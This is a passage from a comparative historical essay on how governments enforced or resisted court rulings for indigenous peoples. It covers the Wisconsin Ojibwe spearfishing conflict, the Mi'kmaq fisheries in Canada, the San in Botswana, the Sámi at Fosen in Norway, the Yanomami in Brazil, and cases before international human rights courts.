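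Tribal leaders were less critical of the police. At the 1989 forum, Maulson said that officers had become more professional, and Michael Allen, chairman of the Lac du Flambeau band, said that the operation had gone well. They spoke only four days into the season, and Allen later asked the state for better protection. But after the season Maulson's group, the Wa-Swa-Gon Treaty Association, sent the police a letter of thanks and invited them to a feast. Grossman's complaint is most convincing about the roads and the spectators' side of the fence, because the police plan focused on getting boats in and out of the water.

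### The governor asks the judge to stop the spearing

Governor Tommy Thompson had sided with anti-treaty groups in his 1986 campaign, according to ICT's *Turmoil in the Northwoods*. In April 1989 he persuaded tribal leaders to limit their catch to 60 per cent of the safe harvest on lakes where they could have taken it all. James Schlender, who directed the tribes' wildlife commission, said they had agreed in exchange for a peaceful season. The harassment got worse, and Allen said his band might take the full amount after all. A federal judge refused to stop the band, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported.

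On Friday 5 May, the night before the anglers' season opened, the state asked Crabb to end the spearing at midnight. Thompson testified in person that "no walleye is worth somebody getting hurt over". Crabb refused, saying that the spearers had broken no laws and that granting the request would let mob rule decide the law. According to UPI's *Spearfishing controversy sparks mass arrests* (1989), she asked, "Can we let the fear of bloodshed destroy our state and our country?" An editorial in the tribal commission's newspaper, reprinted as Cultural Survival's *Spear Fishing Rights in Wisconsin*, later accused the state of punishing the Ojibwe for what their harassers did.

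Crabb's refusal protected the spearers only if police came. Ten sheriffs had said they would not send deputies to the landings unless the governor ordered them to. After losing in court, Thompson told Hanaway to appeal, but he also telephoned for reinforcements, and every northern sheriff sent deputies that night. James Williquette, the sheriff of Vilas County, said they did it only because other officers were in trouble. More than 1,000 people protested at Trout Lake, and police used school buses to take away those they arrested. The Los Angeles Times reported more than a hundred arrests there. UPI reported about 200, which is probably too high, because Crabb later counted 208 for the whole two-week season.

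Within days the Lac du Flambeau and Mole Lake bands voluntarily stopped spearing, as Thompson had asked. He had failed to get a halt from the judge, and the season was nearly over when the bands agreed to one. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) quoted Allen as calling it a gesture of good will that neither state officials nor the people of northern Wisconsin deserved.

The state also offered Mole Lake $10 million and Lac du Flambeau $25 million or $35 million (accounts differ) to give up off-reservation harvesting for ten years. Both bands voted no, although they were among the poorest communities in Wisconsin. The state's members of Congress introduced a bill to change the treaty terms in favour of anglers, but it did not pass. While Thompson tried lawful ways to reduce the spearing, his wardens continued to escort the boats.

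### Suing the protesters

In 1990 Wisconsin made it an offence to interfere with lawful hunting, fishing or trapping. The penalty was up to $500, or up to $1,000 for knowingly disobeying an officer's order to stop. Wardens phased in the law that spring, issuing citations for a first and second violation and arresting people for a third. They planned to arrest people for any violation in 1991. STA had weakened the effect of such penalties by offering to pay them. It announced at least three times in 1989 that it would pay the fines of anyone who crossed police lines, as Crabb noted in *Lac du Flambeau Indians v. Stop Treaty Abuse-Wis., Inc* (1992). Crist kept coming back despite six arrests in two seasons.

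Early in 1991 the Lac du Flambeau band, Wa-Swa-Gon and several spearers sued STA, Crist, other protesters and three sheriffs. The *Voigt* case concerned the state's power over Ojibwe fishing, so the new suit relied mainly on civil rights law. One federal statute gives all citizens the same right as white citizens to hold and use property, and it applies to private people as well as officials. The spearers had to show that their fishing right was property and that the protesters had interfered with it because of race to win under this statute.

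STA objected that the law guaranteed equality, but only the Ojibwe had this fishing right. Crabb answered that the Ojibwe had bargained for the right, and the law protected it like any other property. In her 1992 opinion, she compared the right to a Van Gogh worth $10 million, whose owner is entitled to protection from racial interference even though few people own one.

There was strong evidence that the protesters meant to stop the spearing. Crist had said so publicly, telling people in 1989 that STA's "main objective" was to get boats making wakes, and wardens had watched him make wakes himself. The group also ran a contest to design concrete decoy fish that would break spears. The dispute was over why they wanted to stop it. Crist said he was protecting the fish, and in 1990 STA had asked its members not to shout racial insults or carry racist signs. But Crabb found no sign that the group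 had ever organised a protest against overfishing by anglers, or against building that damaged walleye habitat. Its members had chanted "Spear an Indian, save a walleye", mocked Ojibwe ceremonies and threatened to kill spearers.

On 15 March 1991 Crabb issued a preliminary injunction against STA and the private defendants. It forbade them, and anyone acting with them, to assault spearers or their families, make wakes to disturb them, block their boats, shine lights at them or plant decoys. STA members could still stand at the landings and shout insults, which Crabb thought the Constitution might protect. Loew and Thannum are mistaken in writing that the order banned them from the landings. Crabb refused to issue an order against the sheriffs because the spearers had not shown that any sheriff had declined to arrest a protester who was threatening or causing harm.

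Crabb made the injunction permanent in January 1992. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1993 because the protesters' motive was in dispute and had to be decided at trial. After the trial, in 1994, she found that the interference would not have happened without racial hostility. One piece of evidence was that in 1990 protesters usually saved their derogatory chants until after 10.30 p.m., when most of the reporters had left.

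### Why the crowds went home

A sheriff announced that FBI agents and federal marshals would come north to help in the 1991 season, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI to Help Defend Spearfishing Rights*. They may have deterred some people, but the fullest eyewitness account of that spring's worst night, Hernandez's *Anishinabe Continue Rights Fight* (1991), does not describe them doing anything. On 20 April, five weeks after the injunction, about 250 protesters gathered at Sand and Dam Lakes. Hernandez wrote that they surrounded an Ojibwe woman, her two children and several treaty supporters, and trapped them for an hour while police stayed behind the snow fence. Hernandez was one of the supporters, but Crabb also found that a mob had surrounded a small group of Indians there, pushed in on them and blown whistles in their ears.

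That night was an exception in 1991. Hernandez wrote that the Ojibwe and their supporters outnumbered the protesters at the other landings. Loew and Thannum say that the injunction immobilised the most militant group, and that fear of seeming racist kept others away. Under the injunction, a protester who made another wake risked being held in contempt of a federal court, which could mean jail instead of a fine that STA would pay. This must have mattered to Crist and the other leaders named in the order.

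But the protests had started to shrink before the injunction and the promise of federal agents. Police made 208 arrests in two weeks in 1989 and 76 in nearly four weeks in 1990, so the daily rate fell from about fifteen to three. By 1990 officials had banned alcohol at the landings, and the new state law on interference took effect that April. The state was confident enough to plan for a quarter fewer wardens in 1991. Policing, the state law and the alcohol ban therefore probably caused most of the first drop, while the injunction probably did the most to keep the organisers from rebuilding the protests.

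Local opinion was also changing. In 1990 eleven chambers of commerce warned that continued interference threatened the economy of northern Wisconsin. In April 1991 federal, state and tribal biologists reported in a joint study that spearing had not harmed the fish. That spring Crabb issued her final judgment in the *Voigt* litigation, and neither the state nor the tribes appealed, so opponents could no longer hope that further litigation would end the spearing.

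Before 1985, the state treated any off-reservation spearing as poaching. The Ojibwe took 70,283 walleye in the four seasons from 1986 to 1989, or about 17,600 a year, while anglers caught an estimated 839,000 a year in the same territory. From 1985 to 2002 the Ojibwe took 407,607, averaging about 24,000 a year outside those four seasons. WPR reported in 2023 that tribal members speared an average of 30,000 to 40,000 a year, while anglers took about 200,000 from the same lakes.

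## Since 1999: national courts outside the United States that ruled against their own governments

The Ojibwe had won against a U.S. state, whereas indigenous peoples in Canada, Botswana, Norway and Brazil won against the national government and then needed its police and soldiers to protect them. The rulings differed widely. Canada's Supreme Court acquitted one man, Botswana's High Court declared that people had a right to go home, Norway's Supreme Court found two licences invalid, and Brazil's ordered the government to send in security forces and keep them there.

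### Canada: a right without a number

In August 1993 Donald Marshall Jr., a member of the Mi'kmaq people of Atlantic Canada, caught eels out of season without a licence and sold them. A Nova Scotia court convicted him of illegal fishing, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the convictions on 17 September 1999, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The Marshall decisions*. The justices held that treaties made with the British in 1760 and 1761 protected a right to fish, hunt and gather for a "moderate livelihood".

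Marshall's acquittal needed no enforcement, but the fishing right it rested on also belongs to 34 indigenous communities, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The justices had not said how much fish the right covered or who would set the seasons. Canada's fisheries department and the Mi'kmaq had only the phrase "moderate livelihood" to interpret, without a percentage of the catch like the one Judge Boldt had given the tribes of Washington State.

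Mi'kmaw fishers went out for lobster within days of the Court's ruling. At Burnt Church, New Brunswick, non-indigenous fishers destroyed many of their traps that October. In November the Court refused a commercial fishing group's request to rehear the case, but explained in a second opinion, known as *Marshall II*, that the government could regulate the treaty fishery for conservation and other important public purposes if it could justify the limits. According to Canadian Lawyer, the two decisions limited the right to securing "necessaries" and excluded accumulating wealth.

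The Burnt Church Mi'kmaq kept fishing under their own rules. Federal officers seized their traps, and in the summer of 2000 government boats rammed Mi'kmaw boats. An agreement in 2002 ended the clashes. The Canadian boats were there to stop fishing that the community believed its treaty protected, whereas U.S. federal boats in Puget Sound had gone out to protect a treaty catch. *Marshall II* allowed justified limits on the fishery, so the officers were not simply defying the Court, but nobody would know whether a particular limit was justified until a judge had heard a case about it.

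The government had more success paying for licences, boats and training for communities that would fish under the ordinary commercial rules. According to the federal briefing note, the value of the annual catch of the Atlantic treaty nations' communal commercial fisheries rose from $3 million to $208.5 million in 2021, or from 0.2 to 7.1 per cent of the total landed value. This gain probably would not have happened without Marshall's case. But Ottawa issues these licences and sets their terms, whereas many Mi'kmaq claim a right to run a fishery themselves.

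On the ruling's twenty-first anniversary, in September 2020, the Sipekne'katik First Nation launched its own lobster fishery at Saulnierville, Nova Scotia. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans called it the first self-regulated Mi'kmaw fishery for a moderate livelihood. It opened outside the commercial season, and commercial fishers feared for the stock. They had also complained for years that members of the community were fishing illegally. In October crowds attacked two buildings that held Mi'kmaw lobster, one of which later burned down. Mi'kmaw leaders said the police had stood by. Global News' *Marshall Decision* reported in February 2021 that at least 31 people faced charges connected with the new fisheries and the violence.

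In late November 2020, a Mi'kmaw chief spoke of a possible "historic" deal, but Sipekne'katik broke off talks less than two weeks later. The fisheries minister, Bernadette Jordan, then offered a plan under which moderate livelihood fishers would need federal licences and could fish only in the commercial season. Sipekne'katik and the Assembly of Nova Scotia Mi'kmaw Chiefs rejected it, according to Indigenous Watchdog's *Department of Fisheries*. Other communities have accepted similar terms. ECO Magazine's *Canada Announces Renewal of Interim Understanding to Support Moderate Livelihood Lobster Fisheries* reported a fourth interim authorisation for four Mi'kmaw First Nations, whose members sell their catch during the commercial season.

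Both sides have since asked the courts to settle the matter. Sipekne'katik sued over federal fishing laws that, it argued, make treaty fishing a crime. An alliance of commercial fishers also sued, over Sipekne'katik's lobster rights. CTV News' *N.S. fishers plan appeal after court dismisses lobster treaty rights case* quotes a brief against the alliance, arguing that outsiders should not decide how and when disputes over the band's treaty rights are resolved. *Through the Waves of Conflict* (Curley, 2026) describes a fishery in which several groups feel vulnerable for different reasons. Nobody has defined a moderate livelihood in 27 years, and the fisheries department has kept regulating in the meantime.

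### Botswana: a right for the people on the list

The San, also called Basarwa or Bushmen, hunted and gathered in what became the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The government removed them in 1997, 2002 and 2005 and resettled them in camps outside the reserve. It said it was protecting wildlife and bringing people closer to schools and clinics. The San's supporters suspected that it wanted diamonds. Mail & Guardian's *Bushman land comes home* (2006) dates the first removal plan to 1986, shortly after prospectors found kimberlite, the rock that can contain them.

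Roy Sesana and other San sued in February 2002, less than three weeks after Botswana's government cut off basic services in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve (CKGR). In December 2006 the High Court of Botswana ruled by two votes to one in *Roy Sesana and Others v The Attorney General* that the state had wrongly forced the San off their land, and that it could not keep them out or make them get permits to enter. Justice Mpaphi Phumaphi said that the refusal to let them hunt was "tantamount to condemning the residents of the CKGR to death by starvation". However, Scoop's *Botswana* reported that the judges did not require the government to provide services in the reserve.

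Gordon Bennett, the San's lawyer, said they could go back as soon as they liked, and the *Mail & Guardian* wrote that more than 1,000 displaced people could return immediately. The government accepted the ruling the next day, but the newspaper's *Botswana govt gets tough on Bushmen returning home* (2006) reported that the attorney general, Athaliah Molokomme, had attached conditions likely to frustrate the return. Everyone except the people named in the suit and their young children still needed a permit to enter.

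Botswana's government applied the ruling only to the people who had sued, as General Sherman had done with the Standing Bear order, and its reading was just as defensible. *Indigenous Peoples and Litigation* (Gilbert 2020) notes that the suit listed 243 applicants (the *Mail & Guardian* has 239) and that many other residents learned too late that the ruling did not cover them. San adults who were not applicants could therefore need a permit to visit relatives who were. Gilbert found the same problem in Belize, where the government applied a 2007 land ruling only to the two Maya villages that had sued, and the other villages had to bring a second case.

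The government had also changed the constitution, which contained a clause that let the state restrict other people's entry to certain areas to protect the San. Charles (2022), in *Days of Basarwa in CKGR numbered*, writes that the government repealed a key clause hardly a week before the ruling and that the judges did not know.

Those who returned needed water because officials had disabled the borehole that supplied the reserve's residents in 2002. Some of them asked the courts to let them reopen it at their own expense. The government denied that it was using thirst to keep people out, according to Dinokopila, a legal commentator. The High Court ruled against the residents, but in January 2011 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and held that the state had subjected them to degrading treatment. ESCR-Net's *Mosetlhanyane and others v. Attorney General of Botswana, Civil Appeal No.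 CACLB-074-10* points out that the constitution does not recognise social and economic rights, so the judges had to base their ruling on civil rights. The ruling was fairly easy to carry out because the state only had to let the residents use the borehole, and they and their supporters would pay for the drilling.

In 2024, Botswana's governing party lost power for the first time since independence. The new president, Duma Boko, was a lawyer who had represented the San. An early sign of a different policy came that December, when his administration allowed the family of Pitseng Gaoberekwe, an elder who had died in 2021, to bury him in the reserve. The previous government had refused, and the courts had sided with it. This was an executive decision, and a later government could return to the narrow reading of the 2006 judgment.

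### Norway: invalid licences, working turbines

Two Sámi groups, Sør-Fosen sijte and Nord-Fosen siida, herd reindeer on the Fosen peninsula in central Norway and depend on a limited area of winter pasture. In 2010 the energy regulator licensed two wind farms there, Storheia and Roan. The ministry rejected the herders' objections in 2013 and let construction begin while their case was still in court. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, 151 turbines were standing.

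The Supreme Court of Norway ruled unanimously for the herders in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021). The ruling rested on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minorities' right to enjoy their culture and takes precedence over ordinary statutes in Norway. The eleven justices held that a project violates the article if it has "a substantive, negative impact" on that right, counting the effects of other projects too. They accepted the appeals court's finding that the turbines had ruined important late-winter pasture and that the herds would probably have to shrink dramatically.

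The companies argued that the judges should weigh this harm against the need for renewable power. The Court refused, because a minority's right would mean little if the majority's needs could outweigh it. It left open whether the right could conflict with another basic right, such as the right to a healthy environment, but saw no conflict here because the government could have chosen sites that did less harm to herding. The appeals court had kept the licences valid by awarding money to feed half the herd in a fenced area for about 90 days each winter. Nobody had tried this in Norway, and the justices thought it too uncertain to count as a remedy. They concluded that the licences were invalid.

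The judgment's formal orders were much narrower. The case had begun as a dispute over how much compensation the companies owed. The Court rejected the compensation assessments for both wind farms and gave the companies two weeks to pay the herders' legal costs of about NOK 6.2 million. It set no deadline and gave no instructions for the turbines. The herders also lost, for the time being, the compensation that the lower court had awarded.

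Insurance Journal's *Norway Faces Hard Choices After Wind Turbines Ruled Threat* (2021) reported that the energy minister at the time, Marte Mjøs Persen, did not rule out dismantling the turbines. In December 2021 her ministry gave notice that it might reverse the licensing decisions. It then spent more than a year discussing what to study. Her successor, Terje Aasland, told parliament in March 2023 that the ruling did not legally require the state to remove the turbines or to stop them until a valid licence was in place.

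He was right about removal. The chief justice, Toril Marie Øie, had told a newspaper that the herders had not sued to have the turbines taken down, so the question lay outside the case. Her remark appears in *Facts on the two Fosen wind farms and the Supreme court ruling*, published by Aneo, the operator of the Roan wind farm. It is less clear why the turbines could keep running. Aneo maintained that its licence stayed valid until the ministry made a new decision, and that the turbines threatened herding only "in the longer term". On Aneo's view, a government can leave an invalid licence in force for as long as it is still studying the matter. The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment* takes the opposite view. In April 2022, the institution had written to the ministry that the violation was ongoing and had to stop as soon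 as possible.

On 23 February 2023, 500 days after the ruling, young Sámi activists occupied the energy ministry. Others, including Greta Thunberg, joined them, and the protesters went on to block the entrances of ten ministries. On the eighth day Aasland apologised to the herders and acknowledged that the licences violated their human rights, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Norwegian Government apologises to Sámi reindeer herders on the Fosen peninsula* (2023). It took a week of blockades to get this admission, which the ruling had not produced. Before the apology, the ministry had not stopped a single turbine, but it had held several rounds of consultations, so The Northern Voices' *A Supreme Court Ruled the Turbines Illegal* is too harsh when it claims that the state had done nothing.

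NewsinEnglish.no's *No plans to take down turbines* reported a poll of the surrounding region in which 63 per cent wanted to keep the turbines without violating human rights, 17 per cent wanted to keep them even if that violated human rights, and 20 per cent wanted them removed. A government that enforced the judgment by removing the turbines would have upset most local voters and written off a large investment.

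The Norwegian government arranged mediation instead. The Sør-Fosen herders settled in December 2023. The Nord-Fosen herders were still demanding that the turbines be removed, but settled the following March. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023), the Storheia turbines can run until their licence expires, and the herders can then veto any extension. Fosen Vind pays the herders, and the state agreed to look for extra winter pasture outside Fosen. The Northern Voices puts the payments at NOK 7 million a year for 25 years. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024) contains similar terms and a proposed grant of NOK 5 million for a South Sámi cultural fund.

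The Court had written that the wind farms would violate Article 27 "without satisfactory remedy measures". The ministry treated the settlements as those measures and stopped reconsidering the licences. The turbines have therefore run throughout under the licences the Court found invalid.

Leif Arne Jåma, who leads Sør-Fosen, welcomed the agreement for giving the herders certainty after years of conflict. It also gave them a veto over what happens in the 2040s, which the judgment had not. But they bargained while the turbines were still running, and their alternative was another lawsuit, for removal, against a government that had taken 500 days to admit the violation.

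The state had aimed to have the pasture ready for the winter of 2026/27, but it is late. In September 2025 the agriculture ministry cancelled the tender for an impact assessment because only one valid bid was left. The ministry sent the finished assessment out for comment a year later, and Landbruks- og matdepartementet's *Høring* (2026) lists fifteen reports by the consultants, Norconsult. Comments are due by 26 October 2026, and the ministry expects the process to run into 2027. The proposed area, Håmmålsfjellet–Sålekinna, lies far to the south, and its landowners do not want the reindeer. Their committee, Grunneierutvalget for Hummelfjell-Sålekinna (2026), set up at the ministry's request, declared itself "rasende" (furious) in July. The government may have to overrule the landowners to keep its promise to the Sámi.

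### Brazil: the same court and two presidents

Brazil's Supreme Court went much further than Norway's, giving broadly similar orders to act to two presidents with opposite policies. Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, wanted to open indigenous land to mining, while Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who replaced him in January 2023, promised to expel the miners.

The Yanomami live in the northern Amazon, on a reserve about the size of Portugal. Gold miners fly in to illegal airstrips or come up the rivers. They bring malaria, and the mercury they use to extract gold poisons the fish. The invasion began before Bolsonaro became president. According to the Brazilian government (2023), Hutukara, a Yanomami association, found that the destruction began to climb in 2016 and grew by about 3,350 per cent by 2020. The percentage is so large partly because there was little mining at the start.

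In July 2020 APIB, Brazil's national federation of indigenous peoples, and several political parties brought a constitutional suit, ADPF 709. They argued that the government was exposing indigenous peoples to Covid-19 by failing to keep outsiders away. On 5 August the full Supreme Court ordered three sets of measures. One of them led to a plan to isolate the invaders on the seven most threatened indigenous lands, including those of the Yanomami and the Munduruku, according to a federal presentation held by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress. The Court did not yet order the removal of the miners, because a mass operation might have spread the virus. It also made the government meet indigenous representatives in a "situation room", but the situation room failed.

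On 10 May 2021 miners began shooting at the Yanomami village of Palimiú. They also threw tear gas and stationed boats nearby. A week later, in a separate case, a federal court ordered the government to remove the miners. Instituto Socioambiental's *Brazil court orders illegal miners booted from Yanomami Indigenous reserve* reported that the government had still not complied days later. The army said it was planning operations but gave no dates.

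Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who oversaw ADPF 709, ordered immediate protection for the Yanomami and Munduruku peoples on 24 May (The World, *Mining kills*, 2021). The other justices unanimously confirmed his order in June. It required the government to deploy all the personnel needed to protect them and to keep those personnel in place "while the risk persists" (translation in Conectas, *Supreme Court unanimously orders immediate protection for Munduruku and Yanomami peoples*). During the week of the vote, hooded miners attacked two more Yanomami communities.

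Barroso had little way of checking what the government did. In his June opinion, he wrote that he had learned of the fighting at Palimiú from the press and lacked official documents about it. The federal police and the public prosecutor were to report to him after each operation. He thought the plan for the seven lands could begin removing the invaders if the government executed it "with seriousness".

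Bolsonaro's government sent police and soldiers on short operations, and the miners came back when the forces left. It never announced that it would disobey the Court's order. The Brazilian government's 2023 report says that Bolsonaro's government also ignored at least 21 formal requests for help from the Yanomami. Lula's officials wrote that report and had reason to blame their predecessors, but satellite data also suggest that enforcement failed. By Hutukara's commonly cited figures, mining had scarred about 1,200 hectares of Yanomami land in late 2018 and about 5,000 by the end of 2022. More than a third of that total dated from 2022, after the Court's order.

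### What changed in Brazil after January 2023

Lula's government declared a health emergency among the Yanomami within three weeks of taking office, as photographs of starving children appeared around the world. At the end of January Barroso ordered the removal of miners from the Yanomami reserve and other lands, and an investigation into whether Bolsonaro's officials had committed genocide and disobeyed the courts. The air force restricted flights, environmental agents burned aircraft and camps, and thousands of miners left. The scarred area grew by about 7 per cent in 2023, after growing by more than half in 2022. (It counts all the land that miners have ever damaged, so it cannot fall quickly even if every miner goes.)

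The health figures were much less encouraging. The health ministry counted 343 Yanomami deaths in 2022 and 363 in 2023. Officials said that many earlier deaths had gone unrecorded because mining had forced clinics to close. This is plausible and makes the two years hard to compare, but the new government had certainly not ended the crisis. In January 2024, a year after the emergency declaration, APIB (2024) told the Supreme Court that the crisis persisted.

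By then some miners had returned. Federal prosecutors, who had sued over the same invasion in 2017 and 2020, showed a court that the 2023 measures had been too weak and that the government had never built a promised base to block the Uraricoera River, the main way in. Brasil de Fato's *State must present a new plan against illegal mining* (2024) reported that the court gave the government 30 days to present a new schedule or face a fine of 1 million reais. The prosecutors complained that Lula's government had not done what judges had ordered, as others had complained about Bolsonaro's.

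Even a president who wants to obey a court may have to overcome resistance from his own ministries. APIB complained to the Supreme Court that the Defence Ministry was refusing to provide the logistical support that Lula's decree required. Its petition, as quoted by UNAM, said that his measures found no support "within the government itself". Much of the reserve can be reached only by air, so other agencies could not stay there for long without military aircraft and fuel.

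In 2024 the government began to maintain a continuous presence. It opened a permanent office of the presidency in Roraima, the state where much of the reserve lies, to coordinate the agencies. It also launched a continuing military operation, Catrimani II, which it extended that December. Federal officials have since reported that new mining on the reserve has fallen by more than 90 per cent, and the health ministry has reported fewer deaths. These figures are the government's own, and they do not count the miners who moved to other indigenous lands.

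Several other things changed along with the president. The pandemic, which had made large operations riskier, receded. In April 2023 the Supreme Court made illegal gold harder to sell by suspending a rule that had let gold dealers presume their purchases were legal. Barroso's 2023 order also demanded more than his earlier ones, and the Court monitored enforcement more closely. In February 2024 its staff travelled with officials from the presidency to Apyterewa, another indigenous land, to inspect a removal that Barroso had ordered in ADPF 709, according to a court press release reposted by Publicnow (2024). Such a joint visit would have been hard to imagine under Bolsonaro, who often attacked the justices.

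Even so, the change of president seems to have mattered most in early 2023. The order to keep forces on Yanomami land had been in effect for a year and a half when Lula took office, and the large operations began within weeks. Dealers were still presumed to be buying gold in good faith then, and the price of gold was high. The progress after 2024 is harder to credit to the president, because he had been in office all along. It probably owed more to the permanent deployment, which prosecutors, APIB and the Court had demanded for a year.

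The Catrimani II deployment still depends on the executive. Defence officials extended it by ministerial order, and a future minister could let it lapse without repealing a law or openly rejecting a ruling. Barroso retired from the Court in October 2025, and Lula's term ends in January 2027.

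## Since 2001: international courts with no police of their own

Brazil's Supreme Court had to wait for a willing president, but it could give orders to its own country's police and soldiers, which an international human rights court cannot do. An international court's judgments bind a state, which in practice means the government that lost the case, and that government chooses which ministry, if any, will carry them out.

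Two international courts have ruled for indigenous peoples in land disputes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in San José, Costa Rica, hears cases against countries in the Americas that have accepted its authority. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, belongs to the African Union (AU). Each works alongside a commission that examines complaints first and can refer them to the judges. The treaties behind both courts oblige states to comply with judgments, and the African treaty also requires them to "guarantee" a judgment's execution.

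### What the courts can do when a state stalls

After a judgment, the state must report on what it has done. In the Inter-American system, the victims' lawyers and the commission then comment on the report. The judges may hold a hearing, often in private, or visit the place concerned. They then issue an order listing what remains undone, and the process starts again. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, cites research that found this supervision raises compliance by about 3 per cent a year and depends on campaign groups taking part.

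The African Court's 2020 rules allow similar hearings and orders, but the court did not complete its first compliance hearing until June 2025. Before that, it relied mainly on reports from states, which seldom submitted them.

Each of these steps needs the losing government's cooperation. If the government sends no report, the judges can only remind it. A hearing can end in a new order, but to the same government. Neither court can hold a minister in contempt, whereas Judge Boldt could have held a salmon fisher in contempt for ignoring his quotas. The last step is to tell other governments. The Inter-American Court reports to the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, and the African Court to the AU's assembly of heads of state. Claridge writes that the AU's political bodies typically use diplomatic pressure and public criticism rather than binding sanctions.

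### Awas Tingni: four steps out of five

Awas Tingni is a Mayangna community in the forests of Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. In the 1990s the government let a company log the community's land without its consent. On 31 August 2001 the Inter-American Court ruled that the right to property covers land that a community holds collectively by custom, even without written title. Most later international rulings on indigenous land build on this one.

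The Court gave Nicaragua fifteen months to mark out and title the community's land. Until then, the state had to avoid doing anything that might lead officials or outsiders to interfere with the community's use of the land. Nicaragua also had to create a procedure for titling other indigenous land, spend $50,000 on projects for the community and pay $30,000 in legal costs.

The state paid the money first. According to Gómez Isa, in *The Decision by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, officials delivered a cheque for the costs in February 2002. Officials tried to spend the $50,000 on latrines and a road, which the state should have provided anyway, but the community held out for a student hostel in the regional capital, which opened a year later.

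The land took much longer. A joint commission of officials and community members agreed on little beyond principles. In September 2002 the Court ordered Nicaragua to protect the land from outsiders without delay, but settlers kept arriving. Nicaragua's legislature then passed a titling law, known as Law 445, with five steps. A community applies for title, settles any disputes with its neighbours, has the land surveyed, receives the title, and then goes through "title clearance", which deals with outsiders living on the land.

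The government insisted that Awas Tingni go through this procedure, although the Court had already ordered the state to title the land. The community applied in November 2003. Officials had thirty days to respond but left the application untouched for more than a year. The next step should have taken at most three months but took almost two years. It concerned 41,000 hectares that were also claimed by three Miskito communities, which a state agency had resettled nearby in the 1970s. In February 2007 the regional council gave 20,000 hectares to Awas Tingni and the rest to its neighbours. Awas Tingni never accepted this division as fair.

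In 2006 Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista leader, was running for president and made a pact with YATAMA, the main indigenous party on the coast. The pact included a promise to title indigenous land and cited the Awas Tingni judgment. Ortega took office in January 2007, and the community received title to 73,394 hectares in December 2008. One resident told Gómez Isa's team that the community had knocked on the previous president's door, but the title came only after Ortega took office.

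On 3 April 2009 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights closed the case because Nicaragua had "complied fully" with the judgment. That finding was correct, since the judgment had ordered a title and Nicaragua had issued one. But the community had completed only four of Law 445's five steps, and the fifth, title clearance, remained. Its lawyers told the Court they still worried about outsiders gaining rights on the land, and the commission hoped that clearance would soon follow. The judgment had not ordered Nicaragua to remove anyone, and its ban on harmful acts had applied only until the state issued the title.

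The community asked for title clearance six times between July 2009 and October 2011. In June 2010 the government, under the same president who had delivered the title, announced that it would not evict outsiders from indigenous territories on the coast. A survey in May 2012 counted 424 settler families, up from 43 in 2003. They claimed 91 per cent of the territory, though they may have been using much less. Of the settlers, 62 per cent had come in the previous five years, when the community was about to get its title or already had it. The survey attributed the influx partly to the no-eviction announcement, and also to poverty and to looser logging rules after a hurricane in 2007.

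The community has since become even less likely to get help from its own government or courts. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Nicaragua* describes a 2025 constitutional change that lets the presidency "coordinate" the judiciary and the legislature. Awas Tingni has about 2,400 people, and Cultural Survival reports that they are now resisting mining on their territory.

### Money before land, sometimes

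Other Inter-American cases partly repeat this sequence. In 2012 the Court ruled for the Sarayaku people of Ecuador over an oil company's intrusion on their land. Ecuador paid compensation, and its ministers visited the community in 2014 to apologise, but the state left most of the company's buried explosives in the ground, although the Court had ordered their removal. In Suriname, the Saramaka won an order for collective title in 2007 and still did not have it more than a decade later.

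The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Paraguay to return land to the Yakye Axa in 2005 and the Sawhoyamaxa in 2006, each within three years. When it ruled for a third community, the Xákmok Kásek, in 2010, Paraguay had taken no significant steps in the first two cases, so the judges added a penalty of $10,000 for each month of delay. The Court depended on the government to comply with the penalty too. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, the penalty began accumulating in 2014, and Paraguay had only just begun to pay it ten years later.

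The two earlier communities responded to the delay differently. Paraguay failed to buy the Yakye Axa's ancestral land from its owners, and in 2012 the community accepted a substitute 60 kilometres away. They could not move there until 2022, and without a finished access road they still had trouble reaching clinics, schools and markets. The Sawhoyamaxa refused a substitute. In 2013 they reoccupied their land, citing the judgment as justification, and a year later Paraguay's Senate voted to expropriate 14,404 hectares for them. Years later, officials had still not fully enforced the expropriation, and the community clashed violently with settlers.

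### The Ogiek and the Mau Forest

The Ogiek are hunter-gatherers and beekeepers from Kenya's Mau Forest. Estimates of their number range from about 20,000 to 52,000. Kenyan governments evicted them repeatedly over several decades, and gave some of their land to political allies, loggers and tea growers. In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave them notice to leave. The notice period was thirty days according to the African Court's judgment, and most accounts repeat this figure, but Claridge, who was the Ogiek's lead counsel, puts it at fourteen days, citing the notice itself.

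The Ogiek complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which asked Kenya to suspend the eviction. Kenya did not carry out the eviction that time but gave no other response, and in 2012 the commission took the case to the African Court.

On 26 May 2017 the Court ruled that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to property, culture, religion and development, among others. Kenya had defended the evictions as conservation, but the judges found that protecting the forest could not justify denying the Ogiek's rights, and that the Ogiek were not to blame for its decline. They ordered Kenya to take "all appropriate measures" within a reasonable time and left the details for a second judgment, which came five years later.

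That judgment, on 23 June 2022, was much more specific. It ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million shillings (about $1.2 million) into a community fund and to give the Ogiek collective title to their land. The Court held that the Ogiek owned the forest, rejecting Kenya's argument that it only needed to let them use it. Kenya had two years to issue the title according to Claridge, or one according to Mongabay. It also had to negotiate over the leases it had granted to others, publish the rulings within six months and report on its progress within a year.

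The evictions continued. ESCR-Net counts about 600 Ogiek evicted in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In November 2023 armed forest and wildlife guards attacked some of the communities the Court had ruled for, driving out more than 700 others and burning houses and schools. Mongabay reports 700 households, which would be several times as many people.

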